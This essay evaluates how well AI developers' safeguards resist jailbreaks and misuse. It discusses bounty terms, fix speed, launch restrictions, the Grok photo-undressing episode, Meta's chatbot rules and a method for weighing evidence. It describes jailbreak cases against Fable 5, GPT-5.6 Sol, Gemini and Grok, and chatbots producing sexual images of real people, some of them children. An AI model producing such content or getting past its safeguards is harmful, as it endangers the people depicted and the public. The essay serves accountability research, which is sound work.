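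Permanent secrecy also protects the company's reputation. A company that advertises how well its model resists attack would rather not have someone who finds a flaw announce it. Google shows that a large developer can run a paid programme without requiring permanent secrecy. Its staff describe their approach as "we buy bugs, not silence", though the programme doesn't pay for jailbreaks.

Anthropic uses both approaches. Its cybersecurity programme for Fable 5, launched after the US government suspended the model, is open to anyone and lets participants publish what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than to the severity of the risk, and the timing supports them. Another explanation is that software companies can fix flaws once they know about them, but nobody can protect people from a new pathogen within days. That could justify keeping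 the biology answers more secret, but not hiding the fact that a jailbreak existed.

Gleave and Barton-Cooper have some stake in the rules they want to change. FAR.AI tests models for developers and governments, and both men would gain from being free to publish what they find. But most of their claims about the bounty terms are easy to check against the terms, and those claims are largely accurate.

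### How fast and how far a fix goes

How well a company fixes a reported bypass is better evidence of its safety effort than whether it has a channel for reports. Suppose a researcher reports one bypass to a hypothetical company, Norvale, and withholds 20 variants of it. If the reported version fails a month later but 18 of the variants still work, Norvale has probably just blocked the wording. If only two still work, it has blocked most bypasses of that kind. The researcher should also send some harmless requests on the same subject, because Norvale could have blocked the variants by refusing everything that looked similar.

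Anthropic's response to the Amazon report on Fable 5 is the best-documented fix. Within 18 days of the government's order, Anthropic had trained a classifier that it says stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* points out that the fix made the model more restrictive, although users had already complained about its restrictions.

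The 99% figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, so related techniques might still work. However, Anthropic says the classifier blocks the behaviour the technique had unlocked, so it should still work if the wording changes. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards.

Anthropic gave a fuller account of the bypass after the dispute than during it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Its June 30 post added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic may not have known this at first, because the government's letter gave no details. Still, a journalist who relied on the first statement would have missed the detail that sounds most like help with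 an attack.

Amazon's role makes the report harder to dismiss as an attack by a rival. Jacobs notes in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and might invest another $20 billion.

A fix within 18 days is fast for a company losing sales every day. It shows that Anthropic had the people and methods to respond, but is weaker evidence of how quickly the company would fix a bypass that no government had noticed. Anthropic has since promised to have a team watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and to start work on the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms them.

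That promise depends on who decides what counts as severe. The draft scale that Anthropic is developing with its partners scores a cybersecurity jailbreak on four points: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers can raise but not lower. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, scoring stops at level 0.

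On Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would probably score 0, because weaker models could do everything it unlocked. The company is helping to write a scale on which its own most embarrassing bypass would hardly count. A bypass that adds nothing is less dangerous, so this doesn't make the scale wrong. But a regulator would want someone other than the developer to do the scoring, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave also recommend. They point to software security, where an independent centre in the United States has taken reports, coordinated fixes between companies and published the results since 1988.

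### Staff, budgets and the power to stop a launch

US prosecutors have long experience of telling a real effort from one that exists on paper. When a company breaks the law, they have to decide how much credit to give its compliance programme, meaning the staff and rules that were supposed to prevent this. The Justice Department's guidance, which it first published in 2017 and last revised in September 2024, is built around three questions:

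1. Is the programme well designed?
2. Does it have the resources and authority to work effectively?
3. Does it work in practice?

The guidance warns prosecutors that misconduct doesn't by itself prove a compliance programme was ineffective, and likewise a bypass doesn't by itself prove that an AI company's safeguards were ineffective. It also suggests asking whether compliance staff have ever stopped or changed a deal, and how their technology compares with the technology the company uses to make money. For an AI developer, the equivalent questions are whether the safety team has ever delayed a launch, and how much computing power it gets compared with the product teams.

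An outsider can answer only part of this.

| Question | What the public can see | What an auditor or court could demand |
|---|---|---|
| Well designed? | Usage rules, safety frameworks, bounty terms | Internal rules for grading bypasses, filter tests by risk category |
| Resourced and empowered? | Statements about staffing, departures, reporting lines | Headcount and computing budgets over time, records of launch decisions |
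| Works in practice? | Outside tests, public bypasses that stay open | Every reported bypass with the dates of the reply and the fix, incidents the company never announced |

The first question is the easiest to pass because it's mostly about documents. Norvale could hire a good lawyer to write a well-designed safety policy and then assign one junior employee to apply it, but the programme would fail the second question.

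Companies publish little about their resources, and the little they publish is often hard to interpret. Anthropic doubled the staff working on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards by moving people from other teams. That was a real sacrifice, because those people stopped doing other work the company valued. But Anthropic doesn't give the starting number, and doubling a team of five means much less than doubling a team of 100. It also doesn't say how many stayed after the launch.

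Promised resources are weaker evidence of a safety effort than resources a team has received. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned the next May and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share. The team did long-term research and didn't work on filters against weapons requests, so the episode doesn't show how well OpenAI funds those filters. But it does show why an auditor should ask how much a team received as well as how much the company announced.

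Resignations are also hard to interpret. People leave for better jobs, former employees with a grievance may exaggerate, and those bound by secrecy agreements may say nothing. A resignation is most useful as evidence when the person names a specific decision that documents or colleagues can confirm.

A safety team's power to stop a launch matters at least as much as its budget. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's safety advisers. Most companies have someone with that power. A court or auditor could look for launches the safety team objected to and check whether the company overruled it. If the team never objected, that could mean every launch was safe or that its members had learned objecting was pointless.

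Prosecutors can get these answers because a company under investigation has a lot to gain by cooperating. A buyer has some of the same power before signing a large contract. A journalist has to rely on leaks and on court files, which usually become public years after the decision.

### Launches that companies delayed or restricted

Delaying a launch is among the most expensive things a company can do for safety, because the company loses sales and competitors get time to catch up.

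Anthropic's choices in the months before it launched Fable 5 are evidence of restraint. It held back the more capable Claude Mythos from the public because its own tests revealed how well the model could carry out cyberattacks, as *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* mentions. When it released a version to everyone, it blocked the valuable part. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Fable 5 launched with guardrails that passed cybersecurity and biology questions to an older model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners who use it to defend computer systems. Anthropic had no choice when the government later suspended Fable 5 because of its safeguards, so the suspension isn't evidence of restraint.

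OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-6 Astra. On September 1, 2026, it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, and that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cybersecurity abilities. The version on general sale refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, so OpenAI gave up, at least for a time, some sales to security professionals who wanted those abilities.

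Both decisions are consistent with a company that took the danger seriously and knew its filters were imperfect. A company that had made no effort on safety would have had no reason to restrict anything.

Critics object that a restricted launch is also good advertising, because a company that calls its model too good at hacking for general sale is telling customers how capable it is. Anthropic got this kind of publicity when a Bloomberg Government headline called Fable 5 "Mythos-Like". Vetted access can also be profitable, because banks and governments may pay more for something others can't buy.

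The objection is reasonable, and nobody outside the companies can measure how much the publicity is worth. But if publicity were the main purpose, the company would want a dramatic announcement and as few lost sales as possible. It would have little reason to annoy ordinary programmers, so it would restrict a narrow function that few customers use and quietly relax the limits once press coverage died down.

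Anthropic annoyed users with Fable 5's wide safety margin, and again with the stricter classifier it added after the suspension. A programmer whose debugging session stops for no good reason isn't impressed by the model's power, so marketing probably doesn't fully explain these safeguards, though Anthropic may also have valued the publicity. After the suspension, it also had a strong financial reason to satisfy the government.

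It is too early to apply the same test to Astra. OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen some limits through a programme for security work. The restriction will look like a real safety measure if OpenAI first vets users better or shows that its filters have improved. If it instead drops the limits when a competitor releases an unrestricted model, the critics will have a stronger case.

A company's motive matters more to a regulator deciding whether to rely on voluntary restraint than to a customer who only needs to know whether today's product is safe. The regulator needs the restraint to last, and a company that restricts its models for publicity will stop when doing so no longer brings publicity.

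### What companies block for their own benefit

Companies also block content that would hurt them directly, and their success at this is some evidence of what they could do about other dangerous content. OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks but pays for reports of model answers that reveal proprietary information about the model's reasoning, which competitors could use. Google's AI bounty also excludes jailbreaks but covers theft of a model's parameters.

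Google's choice is easy to defend, because stealing parameters is an ordinary security breach with a clear victim. OpenAI's is harder to defend, because an answer that leaks the model's reasoning comes from the same unpredictable model as an answer about explosives, and staff would have as much trouble reproducing it. If they can assess public reports of leaked reasoning, they could probably assess some reports of answers about explosives. OpenAI's much larger reward for biology jailbreaks is evidence against the idea that it cares more about its secrets than about weapons, but there is still a gap for dangers that no private programme covers.

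In their lawsuit, the parents of Bowen Wan cite OpenAI's firm rule against reproducing copyrighted text. That rule is a weaker comparison because a computer can check an answer word for word against a protected book.

Political censorship looks like a closer comparison, since it also involves recognising subjects rather than exact words. Chinese law forbids public chatbots to produce content that undermines the state, and the chatbot made by the Chinese developer DeepSeek refuses to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Yet DeepSeek's R1 model got one of the worst risk scores in Scale AI's test of weapons and other dangerous requests. DeepSeek clearly knew how to train a model to refuse, or how to put a filter around it, so it had some means of blocking plain requests.

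The comparison doesn't extend to jailbreaks. Users found ways around DeepSeek's political refusals within days of the chatbot becoming popular in January 2025, so its censorship doesn't prove that the company had a robust method it wasn't using for dangerous requests. Censorship is also easier in that a company can refuse every question about Tiananmen Square, lose few customers and please its government, whereas refusing every question about chemistry would make its product much worse.

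Companies sometimes fail to stop misuse even when they have a strong commercial reason to. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on its answers. Anthropic had good reason to prevent this, because it was helping competitors build rival products. Its failure suggests that account checks are hard to get right, and that a few banned attackers returning under new names is weak evidence that a company doesn't care about stopping them.

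A tester can compare how well a model blocks dangerous content with how well it blocks commercially sensitive content. The comparison is fairest if both kinds are about equally hard to recognise, wrong refusals harm the company about equally, and both face the same attacks, such as a single set of jailbreaks. A large gap in how often those attacks succeed would then be hard to explain by technical limits.

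### Grok's image editing

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to edit photos of real women to show them wearing bikinis or less. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. Some of the pictures showed children.

These were plain requests, so a technical limit can't explain the failure. xAI's acceptable use policy already forbade pornographic depictions of real people, so the company had not openly decided to allow such images. Either xAI made little or no effort to enforce the rule, or it decided to tolerate the images and didn't publish that decision.

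xAI's first response was to limit image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers on January 9, 2026. This reduced the number of images and made users easier to identify, but it also turned a harmful function into a paid one. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. On January 14 X announced that it had stopped Grok from editing photos of real people into revealing clothing there, for subscribers too.

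xAI introduced a technical block about five days after its first response, once governments had acted. It could probably have done so earlier. Reuters reporters still got sexualised images of people from Grok the following month, in some cases after telling it that the person didn't consent. By February, xAI had moved from what looked like an absent safety effort to something closer to a weak one.

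Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reports that in July 2026 researchers at Mindgard, an AI security company, got Grok to produce images of nude women and bloody body parts with a simple prompt that never explicitly asked for them. Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the prompt, but Mindgard said the prompt can work after several attempts. SpaceXAI didn't respond to Axios.

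The July result doesn't show that the January fix had failed, because Mindgard's images weren't edited photos of real people. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, believes the technique could produce those too, but the article reports no such test. The same jailbreak had also worked on ChatGPT, whose images looked more realistic, so the July result is only weak evidence that xAI was trying less hard than OpenAI.

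A permissive policy may explain part of the July result. xAI warns in Grok's terms that it may produce sexual or violent material if users choose certain features or use suggestive language. That covers an adult who asks for such an image, but it is a poor defence when the prompt didn't ask for one, because the warning is about material that results from the user's own choices or words.

### Meta's internal chatbot rules

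On August 14, 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They also let it give false medical information in some circumstances and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. According to the document, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules.

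Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It said it had removed the passages about romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them, and a spokesman called them erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. Two weeks later, Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers.

Meta's policy was permissive. The written rules allowed a chatbot to flirt with a child, so better filters built to enforce those rules wouldn't have helped. Meta had put considerable effort into the document, which also set some limits, such as a ban on describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. The passages could in principle have been mistakes, as the spokesman said, since the document was long. But several departments had approved it, and Meta removed the passages only after a reporter called.

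Meta's safety staffing and computing budgets wouldn't have revealed the problem. A bounty for jailbreaks wouldn't have either, because nobody needed a jailbreak to produce it. A tester who saw only the conversations could easily have concluded that Meta had never considered how its chatbots should talk to children.

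## Weighing the evidence: worked judgements

Most evidence about a company's safeguards fits more than one explanation, so a fair verdict has to combine several kinds of evidence. The procedure below orders them to avoid wasted work. Two people who follow it may still reach different verdicts, but they can find the step where they disagree.

### A procedure to repeat

1. Write down the exact product, model version, category of danger and date.
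2. Check whether the company's rules forbade the content before the test. If they allowed it, the explanation is a permissive policy.
3. Find out whether the model answers plain requests, and whether it refuses harmless ones on the same subject.
4. Compare how the model and its competitors handle the same known bypasses.
5. Compare the result with other versions of the model on the same test.
6. Look at what the company did when someone reported a bypass, or when safeguards cost it sales.
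7. Weigh the evidence under each of the four explanations, and name the missing fact that would change the verdict.

Most readers should rely on published tests for steps 3 and 4, because sending dangerous requests usually breaks a company's usage policy and judging the answers takes an expert.

A model's name isn't enough for step 1. When OpenAI released a new GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, people using Codex, its coding tool, or ChatGPT Work still got the July model of the same name, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*. Similarly, LatchBio's *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* reports that the latest release of Grok 4.6 handled disguised biology requests much better than earlier ones. The product matters too. SpaceXAI first offered Grok 4.5 to programmers and in office software, and planned to add it to its consumer apps and X later, so a July test of Grok 4.5 wasn't a test of the chatbot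 on X.

Step 5 works only if the test stays the same. F5 Labs, the research arm of a security company, scores models from 0 to 100 on how well they resist common attacks. F5 Labs (2026) gave Grok 4.3 a score of 16.25 in July. In August, *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not* (F5 Labs, 2026) put the same model at 70.28 and the new Grok 4.5 at 45.20. Grok 4.5 is therefore a big improvement on Grok 4.3 if we use the July score, but a big step back if we use the August one. Either xAI changed Grok 4.3 or F5 changed its test, and until a reader knows which, the scores aren't good evidence of a trend.

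### What each explanation predicts

The ratings in the table are judgements. "Expected" means the evidence would usually appear if the explanation were true, "surprising" means it rarely would, and "neutral" means it might or might not appear.

| Evidence | Absent effort | Weak effort | Technical limit | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's rules already forbade the content | Neutral | Expected | Expected | Surprising |
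| The model refuses nearly all plain requests | Surprising | Expected | Expected | Surprising |
| The model answers many plain requests | Expected | Neutral | Surprising | Expected |
| An old bypass works, although competitors block it | Expected | Expected | Surprising | Expected |
| Only experts with hours to spend find a bypass | Surprising | Neutral | Expected | Surprising |
| The company blocks the same attacks in another, equally difficult category | Neutral | Expected | Surprising | Neutral |
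| A reported bypass stays open for months | Expected | Neutral | Surprising | Expected |
| The company restricts a product at a real cost to itself | Surprising | Neutral | Expected | Surprising |

A row in the table helps distinguish two explanations only if its cells for them differ. Refusing nearly all plain requests is strong evidence against absent effort, but it can't distinguish weak effort from a technical limit, because a company in either situation would refuse them. The row on old bypasses does distinguish those two.

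### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose a tester wants to know whether Norvale, the invented firm, has made a weak effort or none. The tester starts at even odds, then finds that Norvale's model refuses nearly all plain requests. If that result has a probability of 0.9 under weak effort and 0.1 under absent effort, the likelihood ratio is 9:

(1 ÷ 1) × (0.9 ÷ 0.1) = 9 to 1 for weak effort

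Odds of 9 to 1 in favour of weak effort over absent effort give a probability of 90%. The tester then learns that Norvale fixed a reported bypass within a month. If a fix that fast has a probability of 0.6 under weak effort and 0.2 under absent effort, the odds triple to 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%.

Now suppose that the second item is instead Norvale's own system card, which reports that the model refuses 98% of plain requests. On its own, this might also deserve a ratio of 9, and a careless tester would multiply 9 by 9 and announce odds of 81 to 1. But both items have the same cause, which is that the model refuses plain requests. Once an outsider has found this, Norvale's card will probably report it too, whichever explanation is true. The tester should therefore ask how likely the second item is given the first. If the answer is 0.95 under weak effort and 0.90 under absent effort,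 then:

9 × (0.95 ÷ 0.90) = 9.5 to 1

The system card has added almost nothing.

Often two findings overlap only in part. Timm and colleagues had this problem when they estimated what it costs to break a model, because many of their jailbreaks shared techniques. They measured the overlap between two jailbreaks as the number of techniques both use, divided by the number that either uses, leaving out techniques common to all. If n jailbreaks work equally well and overlap by an average of ρ, their correction simplifies to:

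effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten jailbreaks with an average overlap of 0.8 count as about 1.2 separate findings, while ten with an average overlap of 0.1 count as about 5.3. The formula doesn't produce a likelihood ratio, but using it helps avoid counting every jailbreak on a long list as an independent failure.

### Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

A technical limit best explains why some bypasses for weapons and cyberattack requests still worked on these two models in July 2026. Both companies forbid this content. In FAR.AI's test, the models refused all but one of the plain requests, and none of the 1,500 attacks became a universal jailbreak for either model.

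Expert testers still got past the safeguards. According to OpenAI's system card, as relayed by the security firm Penligent, the UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute had also found a jailbreak for the older GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, but GPT-5.5 had resisted all of FAR.AI's attacks.

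OpenAI did put a lot of computing into looking for universal jailbreaks. NeuralTrust, another security firm, cites OpenAI's figure of more than 700,000 hours on specialised chips. Anthropic moved staff from other teams to work on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

Weak effort in cybersecurity is the main rival explanation. A few hours isn't long, and coming first among four companies doesn't prove that a company did all it could. Anthropic took no more than 18 days to close the bypass that Amazon found, so it could probably have closed it before launch if it had looked hard enough. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 after that fix, so its result doesn't apply to the model that Anthropic launched in June.

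We don't know how many hours experts need to break each model in each category, or how many legitimate requests each model refuses. If a competitor's model withstood weeks of attacks in the cyber category without refusing more legitimate work, weak effort would become the better explanation for both Fable 5 and Sol.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro

Outside biology, the evidence points to weak effort. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* treats chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber misuse as risks to guard against, and Gemini refused all but one of the 360 plain requests. An absent effort or a permissive policy is therefore unlikely. Yet two competitors resisted the attacks that succeeded against Gemini, and Google already had a strong filter for biology.

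In late 2025, as in July 2026, all four companies could stop easy requests but differed on difficult ones. The Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists scores for their earlier models on two sets of harmful requests, where 1 is a perfect score. On the simple set, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 all scored at least 0.92. On HarmBench, a harder set, GPT-5 scored 0.98, Claude 0.92, Gemini 0.65 and Grok 0.40.

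Google could object that the comparison favours newer models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) dates from February, while its competitors released Fable 5 and Sol in June and July. That is a fair reason not to treat Gemini 3.1 Pro as Google's best work, but Google was still selling it, and a company can add filters to a hosted model after launch.

The strongest rival explanation is a partly permissive policy, since Rohin Shah's reply to FAR.AI suggests that Google may guard closely against only the worst answers. Google's published account can't settle this. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Google ran the tests its framework requires but published only a quick summary. The verdict would change if a record from before the launch showed that Google had tested these jailbreaks, examined the answers and accepted the risk for stated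 reasons.

### Grok 4.5 on weapons and cyberattacks

Weak effort is also the best explanation for Grok 4.5's behaviour outside biology, and the evidence is stronger than for Gemini because universal jailbreaks were more common. According to xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the company's "most basic safeguard" is training its models to decline requests that show clear intent to commit seriously harmful crimes. Grok 4.5 refused about 96% of FAR.AI's plain requests, so xAI had made some effort.

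F5 Labs also placed Grok 4.5 last on its August leaderboard. This supports the verdict, but it shouldn't count as fully independent evidence, because both testers used common attacks and may have found the same weaknesses.

A permissive policy is again the strongest rival explanation. SpaceXAI describes Grok's safeguards as "non-intrusive" and promises not to restrict any legitimate use. The company may have knowingly accepted more jailbreaks in return for fewer wrongful refusals. That tradeoff could excuse some answers to ambiguous technical questions, but every universal jailbreak also produced answers to openly harmful questions, which it does not excuse.

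It would help to know which filters were running when FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5. In its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026), xAI says its input filter refuses "almost all direct requests" about restricted chemical and biological knowledge. Three months later, FAR.AI found that only 39% of its plain chemistry requests to Grok 4.5 were stopped before the model began to answer. The requests and the versions differ, so both accounts may be accurate. But if xAI had a working chemistry filter and left it off the product it sold to programmers, that was a choice, and launch records giving reasons for it would move the verdict towards a permissive policy.

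None of this applies to later models. In a more recent edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 ranks third with a score of 93.31, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. This suggests that Grok 4.7 resists common attacks well, and makes it harder to argue that Grok 4.5's weaknesses were impossible to fix.

### Grok's image editing

In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress people in photos, and plain requests were enough to get the images. The best explanation is that xAI was making no effort to enforce a rule it had already published. This judgement applies only to the first few weeks, because X's incomplete block in January suggests a weak effort from then on.

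The rival explanation is that xAI knew what the feature would do and decided to tolerate it. The newsletter article *When Grok Becomes A Liability* takes this view, describing Grok as a bet on "permissiveness, speed, and shock value". xAI's marketing makes this plausible, as does its first response of limiting the feature to paying subscribers. But a careless company could have produced the same images. Internal messages or test results from before the launch would show which explanation is right. If xAI's staff saw such images in testing and a manager approved the release anyway, the company had a permissive policy that contradicted its public rules.

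### Common errors

A screenshot of a dangerous answer is a good reason to start testing, but a poor basis for judging the company. It records one answer, usually without the earlier messages or the model version, and the next attempt may end differently. Timm and colleagues found that a company's filter could block a request on one try and let the same request through on another.

Old test results stay easy to find long after the model they describe is gone. VentureBeat's *With little urging, Grok will detail how to make bombs, concoct drugs* describes a test in which an early Grok did worst of seven chatbots. That test is no more useful for judging Grok 4.7 than the July 2026 results are. Good results also go out of date. Kowal and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro lost its predecessor's improvement on persuasion.

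Many testers, including F5, Cisco, Mindgard, Penligent and NeuralTrust, sell security products, so they gain when customers believe that a model needs extra protection. Their findings can still be right, and F5 gave Fable 5 a score of 98, which gives customers little reason to buy more filters. Findings are easier to trust when the tester has published its method and used the same attacks on every model, and when someone without a product to sell has found the same results.

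Publicity can make a moderate result sound like a strong one. After LatchBio's test, xAI announced that Grok 4.6 was the only model to score above 50% both at refusing disguised dangerous tasks and at completing routine ones. Grok may well have struck the best balance of any model tested, but it refused only 59.2% of the dangerous tasks, so the result doesn't show that it is hard to misuse.

Fixing only the reported attacks also doesn't deserve full credit. OpenAI blocked the jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute had shown it, but only a test with unseen variants could determine whether it had fixed the underlying weakness.

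The last error is to infer a company's motives from its model's results. Grok's failures don't prove that its managers were indifferent, nor do the strong results of Claude and GPT prove that Anthropic and OpenAI care more about the public. Choices that require a company to give something up are much better evidence of motive.

### When motive does not matter

A buyer choosing a product for today needs to know how well it is protected, not why. Axios reports that Grok 4.5 cost $2 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads), compared with $5 for Claude Opus 4.8. A school that wanted a chemistry tutor in July 2026 could have weighed that saving against FAR.AI's results for chemistry without judging xAI's character. The school should also have tested the exact product it planned to buy, because protection can depend on filters outside the model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release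 Testing Report* notes that, without safeguards outside the model, Sol occasionally gave potentially hazardous information, such as an analysis of the pandemic potential of viral mutations.

A regulator that sets a minimum standard can also disregard motive. A model that reliably helps with nerve agents is equally dangerous whether the company was careless or did all that anyone could. The regulator can require the company to meet the standard or restrict access until it does.

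The regulator's choice of remedy also depends on the explanation. If the company has made a weak effort, a deadline makes sense because the company can adopt defences its competitors already use. If nobody knows how to build the safeguard, a deadline won't produce it, and the regulator may have to restrict who can use the model. If the company's policy is permissive, the dispute is about what the rules should allow. Motive matters most when a regulator must decide whether to trust a promise about the next model, or a court must decide whether a company knowingly ignored a danger.
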